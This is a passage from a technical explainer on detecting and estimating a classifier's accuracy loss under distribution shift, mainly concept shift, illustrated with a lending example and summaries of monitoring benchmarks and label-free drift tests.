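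When p(x) and p(y|x) change together, the estimate moves, but by the wrong amount. This error may be harder to notice than when the estimate does not move at all.

| Situation | True accuracy | Average Confidence | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| Covariate shift: mix 40/60 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Pure concept shift: B repays 40% | 78.5% | 87.5% | 9 |
| Label shift: default rate doubles | 75% | 86% | 11 |
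| Mix 40/60 and B repays 40% | 62% | 80% | 18 |
| A repays 98%, B repays 63% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |

With both the new mix and the lower repayment rate, accuracy falls by 25.5 points, but Average Confidence falls by only 7.5 points because it reflects the change in the mix and not the lower repayment rate. If a lender had set an alarm for a 10-point fall in Average Confidence, the alarm would not go off.

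Average Confidence can also underestimate accuracy. If the mix moves to 40/60 and group B's repayment rate rises from 70% to 85%, true accuracy rises to 89%. Average Confidence falls to 80%, and the lender may replace a model that has improved.

Label shift produces a large error as well: Average Confidence falls by 1.5 points when accuracy falls by 12.5.

### Changed concept, unchanged accuracy

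In the last row of the table, group A's repayment rate rises and group B's falls, and their effects on accuracy cancel out. The concept has changed for every applicant, but accuracy has not, and the estimate is correct. A method that detects concept shift should raise an alarm here, but one that detects lost accuracy should not. If covariate shift alone lowers accuracy, only the second method should raise an alarm.

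Which of the two a lender needs to detect depends on how it uses the model. A lender that only needs the share of correct predictions has no problem, but one that sets interest rates by the scores now charges group B too little and group A too much.

The estimate is correct only because the two changes cancel at the current mix of applicants. If an advertising campaign later moves the mix to 40/60, true accuracy becomes 77%, but Average Confidence gives 80%.

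### Where concept shift comes from

A common cause is a variable that affects the label but is missing from the inputs. If u is such a variable, then

p(y|x) = sum over u of p(y|x, u) · p(u|x).

Even if p(y|x, u) never changes, p(y|x) changes whenever u becomes more or less common among people with the same recorded features.

Suppose members of group B with a job repay 80% of the time, those without one repay 30% of the time, and the lender does not record employment. When 80% of the group have jobs, the group's repayment rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%. After a large employer closes, only 20% have jobs and the rate falls to 40%, which appears in the lender's data as pure concept shift.

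If the lender had recorded employment, the same closure would have been a covariate shift. A calibrated model would predict "repays" with a score of 0.80 for group B members with a job, and "defaults" with a score of 0.70 for those without one. Its accuracy would have fallen from 89.9% to 88.1%, and Average Confidence would have estimated both figures correctly. Whether an event causes concept shift depends on which variables the model receives.

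*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) traces several kinds of shift to such hidden variables. A hidden variable produces covariate shift if it affects only the inputs, which in turn determine the label, and label shift if it affects only the label, which in turn shapes the inputs. Reddy and colleagues consider it more usual for the hidden variable to affect both, in which case p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once. Their example is a model that predicts from household data who receives food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different chances of receiving them.

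People can also change the relation deliberately. Kivimäki and colleagues regard concept shift as typical of fraud detection and other adversarial settings. A fraudster who learns which transactions a bank blocks has a reason to imitate the ones it approves.

Predictions can change behaviour without any hostile intent. Kivimäki and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where what a system shows people affects what they later choose. The early-warning score also changes behaviour when it prompts earlier treatment.

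A change in the label's definition is the simplest cause of concept shift, and often the easiest to find. A lender that tightens its definition of default knows the date of the change and can relabel old records under the new definition. It can then recalibrate its model before the first new loan matures.

### Estimates on real data

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from real records. In each task, the target data come from a different group, place or institution than the source data. Kivimäki and colleagues trained a model for each of eight tasks and tested CBPE, whose accuracy estimate is the same as Average Confidence's, on 1,000 batches of 500 cases.

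| Task | Source and target differ by | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Error of target estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | School | 94.2% | 58.6% | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | Type of institution | 95.7% | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | Race | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.63 |
| Food stamps | Region | 84.9% | 82.6% | 1.60 |
| Hospital readmission | Admission source | 66.6% | 62.5% | 1.94 |
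| Hypertension | Body mass index | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.21 |
| Income | Region | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.69 |
| Unemployment | Education | 97.3% | 96.2% | 0.14 |

These errors are small in percentage points, and Kivimäki and colleagues call them relatively small in most cases, but they look larger next to the changes in accuracy that the estimator was supposed to track. In five of the eight tasks, the error is at least two-thirds of the fall in accuracy, and for hypertension and income it is more than nine-tenths. The published errors also seem to be averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, since an error of 0.05 points is far below the chance variation in a batch of 500. The error for a single batch would usually be larger.

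The College Scorecard task is to predict which colleges have low completion rates. The share of such colleges rose from 12.7% in the source to 31.1% in the target. The accuracy estimate was nearly exact even though accuracy fell by almost 8 points. The precision estimate was off by 2.84 points, so errors in different parts of the data probably cancelled in the accuracy estimate.

The worst case is ASSISTments, an online learning platform where the model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The model's accuracy at the target schools was 58.6%, but the average estimate was about 90%. The share of correct answers had fallen from 69.5% to 43.7%. If this were only label shift, the model would have identified the same share of wrong answers in the source and the target, and its accuracy would have been about 90%. The published precision and recall imply that this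 share instead fell from 84% to 27%. Reweighting by class assumes label shift, so it would have given almost the same wrong estimate as the confidence scores.

These numbers do not show how much of the failure is due to concept shift, because the scores could have been wrong for inputs of this kind even without it, which is the first part of the bias. The failure is unlikely to be due to a weakness of one model, because all 11 types of model that Gardner and colleagues tested on this task had target accuracies between 55% and 59%.

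### How common concept shift is

Researchers need labels from both source and target to measure how much of a fall in accuracy comes from concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides a method, DISDE, that attributes the change in a model's loss, such as its error rate, to three causes: more of the harder but familiar cases, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

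The method compares source and target on a shared distribution of inputs, which is high only where both are high. One choice is

shared(x) proportional to pₛ(x) · pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)).

For the lender's old mix of 70/30 and new mix of 40/60, the shared mix is 56/44. With the old repayment rates, accuracy on the shared mix is 84%, so moving from the old mix to the shared mix accounts for 3.5 of the 25.5 points lost. With the new rates, accuracy on the shared mix falls to 70.8%, so DISDE attributes 13.2 points, about half of the loss, to concept shift. The remaining 8.8 points come from moving to the actual target mix. Average Confidence's error is larger, at 18 points, because it depends on how many target applicants the change affects.

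Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. Their benchmark is called WhyShift. It includes these cases:

| Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
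| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

In a study of 169 source-target pairs, concept shift was the main cause of the drop in most pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The share was 80% according to the paper's introduction and 87.2% according to its results. Neither figure shows how common concept shift is when accuracy falls less. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason. For example, people with the same age, education and occupation may have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and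 again found concept shift to be the most common type.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined far more pairs. It trained models on one US state and applied them to another, predicting income, change of address and public health insurance. Each of these three tasks has 2,550 pairs of states, for a total of 7,650. The shifts were mainly changes in p(y|x). The pairs provide less evidence than 7,650 independent ones would, because all three tasks use the American Community Survey and the same states recur in many pairs. The study also shares authors and a measurement method with WhyShift.

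Most of this evidence compares different places, but a monitoring team usually follows one population over time. The comparison of 2010 with 2017 is closer to that situation, and concept shift explains only 13% of the fall there. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that changes in the inputs were prominent only in their data on shifts over time. One dataset is too little to conclude that concept shift over time is rare, especially for fraud or for credit in a recession. But a lender entering a new country has more reason to distrust its confidence scores than one staying in the same market for another year.

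The apparent conflict between TableShift and WhyShift probably comes from how TableShift measures concept shift. TableShift found that accuracy fell more where class frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, but found no clear relation between the fall in accuracy and its measure of concept shift. It suggests that covariate shift may explain most of the remaining differences. However, its concept shift measure compares a neural network's internal activations on source and target inputs and uses no target labels, so under pure concept shift it would be zero however much accuracy fell. It also had a correlation of 0.99 with TableShift's measure of covariate shift, so the two probably reflect the same thing.

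A change in class frequencies doesn't rule out concept shift either. When group B's repayment rate falls to 40%, the lender's overall default rate rises from 12.5% to 21.5%. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in p(y), including this one.

Kivimäki and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that all TableShift datasets contain concept shift, so they did not use them to study covariate shift. In their later paper, they describe the types of shift as unspecified or unknown, which is safer. Reddy and colleagues also report concept shift in eight of the datasets, but seven of their eight values exceed the measure's maximum for a yes-or-no label, so the values don't show how large the shift is. Some change in p(y|x) is likely whenever data come from a different region or hospital. How much it affects an accuracy estimate depends on how large the change is and whether its effects cancel.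 On College Scorecard, an estimate stayed accurate despite whatever change there was.

### Why images are different

Concept shift is less of a concern when the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat even if it is blurred or comes from another country. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue, as do Zeng and colleagues, that people label images by applying their knowledge to the image itself, so p(y|x) rarely changes much unless the labelling is very noisy. Covariate shift is therefore a fair assumption for many image classifiers.

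Even without concept shift, miscalibration can bias Average Confidence. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, Average Confidence was wrong by more than 20 points on images of unfamiliar subpopulations, even though the labels kept their meaning, because the models were overconfident on those images. A team that monitors an image classifier can reasonably worry less about concept shift and more about miscalibration on new kinds of image.

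The argument also depends on what the label is. A chest X-ray contains most of the information a classifier needs to predict whether a fracture is visible, but whether the patient will return to hospital within a month also depends on treatment, home care and admission policy. Like the lender's employment records, these are missing variables, and they can change while the X-rays look the same.

### Inputs outside the range of the source

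Confidence-based estimators can also fail without any change in p(y|x). If some target inputs never occur in the source, cₛ(x) is undefined for them, and source labels cannot be used to check their confidence scores. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that models cannot be expected to give accurate confidence scores in regions they have never encountered.

Suppose 20% of the lender's applicants now come from a new group C, and groups A and B make up 56% and 24%. The model gives group C a score of 0.90, perhaps because its members resemble group A. Average Confidence rises to 88%, but if group C repays 60% of the time, accuracy is 82%. The concept need not have changed, since group C may always have repaid at that rate and the lender had no data on it.

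Unlike concept shift, the arrival of new applicants is visible in the inputs. For this reason, Kivimäki and colleagues recommend combining any confidence-based estimator with input monitoring. An alarm shows which part of the estimate has no support, but not whether accuracy has fallen. If repayment rates in groups A and B have not changed, correct predictions for those groups contribute 70 percentage points to accuracy. Group C contributes between 0 and 20, so accuracy lies between 70% and 90%. Labels from group C alone would narrow this range.

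New inputs are harder to recognise when there are many features. A lender may have made loans to 20-year-olds and loans of $50,000, but never a loan of $50,000 to a 20-year-old. Each value is within its usual range, so a monitor that checks one feature at a time will miss the new combination. There may also be no sharp boundary between rare and absent inputs. If the source data contains three such loans and all three borrowers repaid, the lender has labels for the combination but knows very little about its repayment rate.

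## What tests on unlabelled data can and cannot detect

A test on unlabelled data only has to signal that something has changed since training, which is easier than estimating accuracy. Some tests can detect very small changes in the inputs. Under pure concept shift, however, no such test raises an alarm more often than it would if nothing had changed.

An alarm's false-alarm rate is the chance that it sounds when there is no change, and monitoring teams often set it at 5%. Its power is the chance that it sounds when there is a change.

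### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test measures how much a sample of target inputs differs from a sample of source inputs. It detects a shift if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. In the loan example, the test can compare group B's share of applicants in the old and new samples. If an advertising campaign changes the mix from 70/30 to 40/60, 100 old and 100 new applicants are usually enough to detect the change, since the expected difference of 30 points is about four times its standard error.

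Many teams use a fixed formula instead of a test. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* lists the population stability index among the popular choices. The index adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) over all groups. It is 0 when the mix stays the same and about 0.38 after the campaign.

The simplest way to test many features is to test each one separately, but this can miss changes in how features combine, such as the first $50,000 loan to a 20-year-old. In an example from *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2, but separate tests on the two features found no change, even with 50,000 cases from each distribution.

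Distances between whole distributions can capture such changes, but they take long to compute on large datasets. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, reduce the work by using batches:

1. Split the training data, a reference sample from the same distribution and the new data into n batches of k cases each.
2. Measure the distance from each training batch to one reference batch and to one new batch.
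3. Subtract one distance from the other.
4. Sound the alarm if a t-test shows that the average difference is not zero.

Calculating one common distance for 5,000 cases takes about 25 million comparisons between pairs of cases, and testing it usually means repeating the calculation hundreds of times. If the cases are split into 50 batches of 100, calculating the distances for all the batches once takes about 500,000 comparisons.

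The developer can also train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, as PAPE does to compute its weights. The developer trains it on part of the data and measures its AUC on the rest. The AUC is the chance that a random new case gets a higher score than a random old one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. After the campaign, the best possible AUC is 0.65, because group B members are more common than before but were already present in the old data.

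### Comparing scores and explanations

The same tests work on a model's confidence scores. After the campaign, the share of applicants with a score of 0.70 rises from 30% to 60%, and a two-sample test easily detects this change.

Mougan and colleagues instead test feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where aⱼ is the feature's coefficient and μⱼ its mean. They compute these values for held-out source cases and for new cases, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's coefficients show which features now influence the model differently.

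In the example with the changed correlation, the attributions differed, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the predictions. Suppose a model adds x₁, which lies between 0 and 1, to x₂, which lies between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges, the predictions keep the same distribution, but the average contribution of x₁ rises by 1 and that of x₂ falls by 1.

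*When to Trust a PFN* proposes a more elaborate alarm called CALD. It is for neural networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and then classify real cases by using labelled examples as part of their input. CALD works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled source cases as an anchor.
2. Train the final part of the network for 50 steps to classify the anchor correctly while contradicting its original predictions on a batch of 128 unlabelled cases.
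3. Record how well the network fits the anchor afterwards.
4. Do the same with 50 batches of source cases to establish the normal range.
5. Sound the alarm if a new batch leads to an unusually good fit.

Contradicting the predictions on the batch interferes with fitting the anchor if the two are similar, but the network can do both if they look very different.

### Sequential tests on predicted errors

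Repeating a test increases the risk of a false alarm. A lender that runs an independent 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test keeps the total risk below a chosen level, however long it runs. In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas published such a test for a model's errors, but it needs a label for every new case.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors with the output of a second model:

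1. Train the second model on labelled source cases to predict the size of the first model's errors.
2. On other labelled source cases, choose a cutoff for the predicted error and one for the true error. At most 20% of the cases above the first cutoff may lie below the second, and within that limit the second model should find as many large errors as possible.
3. In use, keep track of the share of cases the second model flags, meaning those above the cutoff for predicted error.
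4. Subtract the share of source cases it flagged wrongly, and allow for sampling error.
5. Sound the alarm if the result is clearly higher than the share of source cases it flagged correctly.

Suppose the second model flags 20% of source cases, made up of 17% with large errors and 3% with small ones. If it later flags 30% of new cases, the method's estimate is that at least 27% have large errors. The method raises an alarm if the increase from 17% to 27% exceeds the allowance for sampling error and any tolerance the team has chosen.

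This reasoning depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases make up no more than 3% of the new cases. If many new cases only look difficult, the assumption fails and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but a team without labels cannot check whether the same is true of its own data.

The 20% limit is also hard to meet with two classes when each prediction counts as either right or wrong. If more than 80% of the flagged predictions were wrong, the developer could reverse them and get a better model. The limit is easier to meet with a graded error, such as the distance between a predicted probability and the outcome.

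The second model does not have to be very accurate. In tests with artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. The alarm still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Amoukou and colleagues also trained income models on 2014 census data from each US state and Puerto Rico, then applied each model to the other 50 regions over five years. The alarm detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of alarms were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small.

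### Why the power equals the false-alarm rate

Let D be the labelled source data, f the fixed model and X₁, …, Xₙ the new inputs. Some tests also use random numbers U, for example to split the data. All the alarms above have the form

alarm = φ(D, f, X₁, …, Xₙ, U),

where φ is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula contains no new labels.

Without a shift, the new inputs come from pₛ(x). Under pure concept shift they come from pₜ(x), which is the same distribution. Nothing else in the formula depends on whether a shift has occurred. The value of φ therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and

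P(alarm under pure concept shift) = P(alarm without a shift) = false-alarm rate.

If concept shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, a test on unlabelled data with a 5% false-alarm rate has only 5% power to detect the shift, whether the lender has 100 new applicants or 100 million. The same argument applies to p-values, to the AUC of a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, and to the time a sequential test takes to raise an alarm. If the inputs depend on each other, as successive card payments do, the argument requires the distribution of the whole sequence to stay the same, not just that of each input.

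A test can raise an alarm soon after a concept shift without having detected the shift. If the lender runs its weekly 5% test for a year after group B's employer closes, the chance of at least one alarm is 93%, the same as if the employer had stayed open.

A small change in the inputs adds little power. For independent inputs,

power ≤ false-alarm rate + n × d,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. If the mix moves from 70/30 to 69.9/30.1, d is 0.001. With 100 new applicants, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have more than 15% power, however far group B's repayment rate has fallen.

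### Apparent exceptions

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A fixed network computes them from the input alone, so their distribution, like that of its final score, does not change under pure concept shift. The same is true of feature attributions, which depend only on the model, the input and a background sample of inputs, and of the outputs of Amoukou and colleagues' second model, which learns only from source labels.

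The proof covers CALD even though CALD retrains the network, because the retraining uses only old labels, new inputs and the network's own predictions. It also covers an alarm that uses a foundation model, as FRAP does, as long as nobody updates that model with new labels.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* includes an experiment that detects concept shift by comparing attributions, but it uses new labels, so it is consistent with the proof. The label is x₁²x₂ plus noise in the old data and x₁x₂² plus noise in the new data, while the inputs keep the same distribution. Tests found no difference in the inputs, labels or predictions, but a clear one in the attributions. The attributions came from two models, and the second had learned from the new labels. The original model's attributions would have kept the same distribution. The thesis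 presents this as a way to use attributions when new labels are available.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that looking inside a model can reveal problems that do not show in its predictions. They construct two models that make identical predictions on all test data, but one gives a large weight to a feature that is always zero in that data. That model starts to fail when the feature becomes active in use. Comparing the two models' weights reveals the difference. Inspecting weights does not help under concept shift, however, because there is only one model and its weights are the same before and after the shift.

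The same limit applies to the census results of Amoukou and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues found that p(y|x) often differs between states, but the mix of inputs differs too, and the alarm can respond only to the difference in inputs.

Information from outside the data can reveal a pure concept shift. For example, the lender may read in the news that group B's employer has closed. A concept shift can also stop being pure when past outcomes affect later inputs. If returning customers' applications list missed payments, a wave of defaults will eventually change the inputs.

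### An experiment with exchanged labels

*When to Trust a PFN* tested the limit directly on ten datasets. It created a concept shift by swapping the class labels of the new cases while leaving the inputs unchanged, and label shifts by changing the class proportions.

The table shows how well CALD separated shifted batches from normal ones. Its AUC is the chance that a shifted batch scores as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The no-shift column gives each dataset's baseline.

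| Dataset | AUC, no shift | AUC, concept shift | Fall in accuracy under concept shift (points) | AUC, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.51 | 64.9 | 0.98 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.60 | 82.7 | 0.57 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 91.3 | 0.98 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 0.79 | 87.2 | 1.00 |
| Credit Default | 0.57 | 0.56 | 66.5 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes Readmission | 0.55 | 0.54 | 77.3 | 0.58 |
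| Folktables | 0.56 | 0.54 | 61.4 | 0.99 |
| PACS | 0.60 | 0.57 | 96.7 | 1.00 |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.87 | 52.2 | 0.76 |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.56 | 98.2 | 0.92 |

On nine of the ten datasets, detection under concept shift stayed within 0.03 of the baseline. It rose on Covertype because the researchers sampled the cases by class. Exchanging the labels slightly changed which inputs they drew, and CALD detected that change. The baseline on UCI Heart is high because of a peculiarity in how the source data were split.

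Each result comes from only two runs, but the proof rules out any other outcome as long as the inputs stay the same. The experiment is mainly useful for detecting hidden changes in the inputs, like the one on Covertype.

CALD detected label shift well on seven datasets, although accuracy barely changed. It missed the label shifts in Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where inputs from different classes overlap so much that changing the class proportions hardly changes the overall distribution of inputs.

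### Alarms without a loss of accuracy

Inputs can change without affecting accuracy, for example when the change is in a feature that the model does not use. When the thesis on feature attributions shifted such a feature, a test on the inputs detected the shift, while tests on the predictions and attributions correctly detected no change.

An alarm that ignores unused features can still go off unnecessarily. According to *When to Trust a PFN*, a change in the inputs affects accuracy only if it changes how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes. CALD and similar alarms also respond to changes among cases the model classifies correctly.

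More data can make this worse. If the lender's mix moves from 70/30 to 69/31, accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. With 100,000 old and 100,000 new applicants, the one-point difference in the mix is almost five times its standard error, so the test will almost certainly raise an alarm.

The study compared CALD with 15 earlier alarms on 14 datasets with known shifts. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which happened on seven datasets. The percentages below are averages of the published rates over either the seven harmful shifts or the seven harmless ones.

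| Alarm | Sounds under harmful shift | Sounds under harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with the TabICL network | 95% | 43% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| Kernel distance (MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Test on all class probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| CALD with the TabPFN network | 77% | 53% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |

The kernel distance detects nearly every harmful shift, largely because it nearly always raises an alarm. CALD with TabICL better balances detecting harmful shifts against raising false alarms, but its advantage over an alarm based on the highest class probability is modest. That advantage may also be overstated, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset.

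In the Adult Income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 earlier alarms went off on almost every batch, while CALD did not go off at all.

The researchers also tried raising an alarm only if the model's mean confidence had fallen too. In a separate test with TabPFN, this reduced the rate of unnecessary alarms from 50% to 17%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The extra condition depends on the model being reasonably well calibrated, because an overconfident model's mean confidence could stay high during a harmful shift and prevent the alarm.

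### One alarm, several possible causes

An alarm also does not show which kind of shift has occurred. In the kidney example, covariate shift and label shift produce the same distribution of inputs, so any alarm is equally likely to sound under either, although one lowers accuracy and the other raises it.

Similarly, when the lender's mix moves to 40/60, the alarm is equally likely to sound whether or not group B's repayment rate has also fallen. A stronger signal means only that the inputs have changed more.

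### A monitor that moved too little

Shakhovska and colleagues also followed a text classifier over several months. It used the text of messages in 11 Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine to predict which ones readers would forward most. They trained it on 4,000 messages from January 2026 and applied it to later months without retraining. For the label-free monitor, they published monthly averages of one minus the model's highest class probability, so subtracting each figure from 1 gives the Average Confidence estimate for that month.

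The last column shows how well a classifier could tell each month's messages from January's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Month | Monitor | True error | Change in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.20 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.40 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 0.75 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 0.65 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 0.57 |

From January to May, the monitor rose from 0.212 to 0.242, while the true error rose from 0.134 to 0.346. Average Confidence would therefore have shown a 3-point fall in accuracy instead of the actual 21. After March, the monitor fell slightly while the error kept growing. The messages differed most from January's in March, so an alarm based on the inputs would also have wrongly suggested that the problem was easing after that.

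Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that the monitor tends to rise with the error (rank correlation 0.60). In a similar study of Reddit posts the correlation was 0.90, but there too the monitor rose only slightly, from 0.241 to 0.268, while the error more than doubled, from 0.153 to 0.345. A team could use such a monitor as a rough warning, but not to judge how much accuracy the model has lost.

The Telegram study did not isolate concept shift, because the messages also changed considerably, and poor calibration on new topics could explain part of the gap. Some of the jump in error from January to February may not be due to a shift. With 300 training messages, accuracy fell by only 1 point between these months, but with 4,000 it fell by 10. This could happen if some January test messages were also in the training data. But from February to May, the error still rose by about 11 points and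 the monitor by only 1.

### What "unsupervised concept drift detection" means

Many papers claim to detect concept drift without labels, usually by testing whether p(x) has changed. This is consistent with the proof because "concept drift" often means any change in the joint distribution p(x, y), including a change in p(x) alone.

Tan and colleagues use this broad definition. They write in their abstract that the method can "accurately detect concept drifts", but they test whether old and new inputs have the same distribution. They state that, without labels, one can detect a change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) also changes, but not a change in p(y|x) alone. In one of their simulations, the mean of each of 100 features moves by 0.03 standard deviations. None of the simulations contain labels, so the results show how well the method detects changes in inputs, not losses of accuracy.

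Hinder and colleagues define drift as a statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. An unsupervised detector tests whether the inputs depend on time. In concept shift, the labels of cases with the same input depend on time, and one kind of dependence can exist without the other. Their survey is mainly about monitoring systems such as factory equipment, where a test on the input distribution p(x) is suitable because a change in the sensor readings may itself be the fault engineers are looking for.

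A lender that uses the same test to monitor a classifier has to assume that harmful changes in p(y|x) come with changes in the inputs. Tan and colleagues consider a company that interprets new changes in the inputs using records of earlier checks, made when labels were still available. This can work if concept shifts still affect the inputs as they did before. But if group B's employer closes and the mix of applicants stays the same, the records do not help.

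## Assumptions that make concept shift visible without labels

Without new labels or outside information, a concept shift can be detected only through changes in the inputs. An assumption that links p(y|x) to p(x) makes this possible by ruling out some possible changes, usually including pure concept shifts, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. If group B's employer closes and the mix of applicants stays at 70/30, any method that uses only source labels and current inputs gives the same answer as before, whatever its designers assumed. Such methods help where harmful changes in p(y|x) also change the inputs, and a monitoring team needs reasons from outside the data to believe that they do.

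### Solving for new class frequencies

Label shift, the most familiar of these assumptions, says that class frequencies can change but the inputs typical of each class stay the same. In the kidney example, the model flags 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it. A flagged share of 78% therefore means that the share of diseased patients, q, is now 80% and accuracy is 86%.

This calculation uses the model's predictions and not the inputs themselves. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, mentions the general version, Black Box Shift Estimation, among the standard ways to correct label shift. There is one equation for each predicted class i:

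Pₜ(model predicts i) = sum over classes j of Pₛ(model predicts i | class j) · pₜ(j).

The developer measures the conditional rates on labelled source data, counts the model's predictions on the target data, and solves for the class frequencies pₜ(j). The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution.

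The estimate of q is more precise when the two rates are further apart. With 500 patients, the flagged share of 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6, the gap between the two rates, gives a standard error of 3.1 points for q. If the model flagged 55% of diseased patients and 45% of healthy ones, the gap would be only 0.1, and the standard error for q would be more than 18 points.

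Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In the kidney example, no value of q can produce a flagged share above 90% or below 30%, so a share of 95% would rule the assumption out. Checking more inputs makes the test stricter. Suppose swollen ankles occur in 60% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the flagged share implies that q is 80%, half of all patients should have swollen ankles. If only 20% do, no single value of q fits both symptoms. But a good fit does not prove label shift, because other changes can produce the same distribution of inputs.

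The assumption is plausible in an outbreak, when more people fall ill but the illness looks the same. It is less plausible when a screening programme begins to find patients earlier, because their symptoms may be milder.

### Detecting an outbreak as patients arrive

Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, use the assumption to detect changes in class frequencies as soon as possible. In their example, an existing classifier uses simple measurements such as temperature, vomiting and white blood cell count to estimate the chance that a patient has dengue, a mosquito-borne infection. The share of patients with dengue can rise quickly, and a confirmatory test isn't always available.

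For each new patient, the method calculates how much more common such a patient is after the change than before it. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the classifier's estimated probability of disease s(x) and on the old and new shares of diseased patients, π and π′:

λ(x) = [π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)] · s(x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

One version of the alarm then keeps a running product,

Rₜ = max(1, Rₜ₋₁) · λ(xₜ),

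and sounds when Rₜ passes a threshold.

In the kidney example, the share of diseased patients rises from 50% to 80%, so λ(x) = 1.2 · s(x) + 0.4. A patient with high blood pressure has a 75% chance of disease in the source, so the product is multiplied by 1.3. A patient with normal blood pressure has a 12.5% chance, so it is multiplied by 0.55. Before the change, the product tends to shrink, but it is kept from falling below 1 so that old evidence against a change doesn't delay a later alarm. After the change, it grows by about 7.6% per patient and goes from 1 to 100 in about 60 patients. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

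A hospital usually doesn't know in advance how common the disease will become. Evans and G'Sell therefore average the evidence over a range of possible new frequencies, using only a window of recent patients. They report better detection than existing methods in simulations and on real dengue data. They prove that the method is close to optimal if the classifier's scores are close to the true source probabilities. The method still worked well in the simulations when the label-shift assumption was slightly wrong.

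### Whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs

Causal knowledge can help a team judge whether a concept shift is likely to show in the inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect contain no information about each other. Under this assumption, a change in the mechanism gives no reason to expect a change in the distribution of the cause.

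When inputs cause labels, p(x) is the distribution of causes and p(y|x) is the mechanism. The loan example roughly fits this case, since an applicant's circumstances affect repayment. A change in the mechanism, such as group B's employer closing, can happen without changing who applies. Monitoring the inputs therefore gives little evidence about whether p(y|x) has changed, whether or not it raises an alarm.

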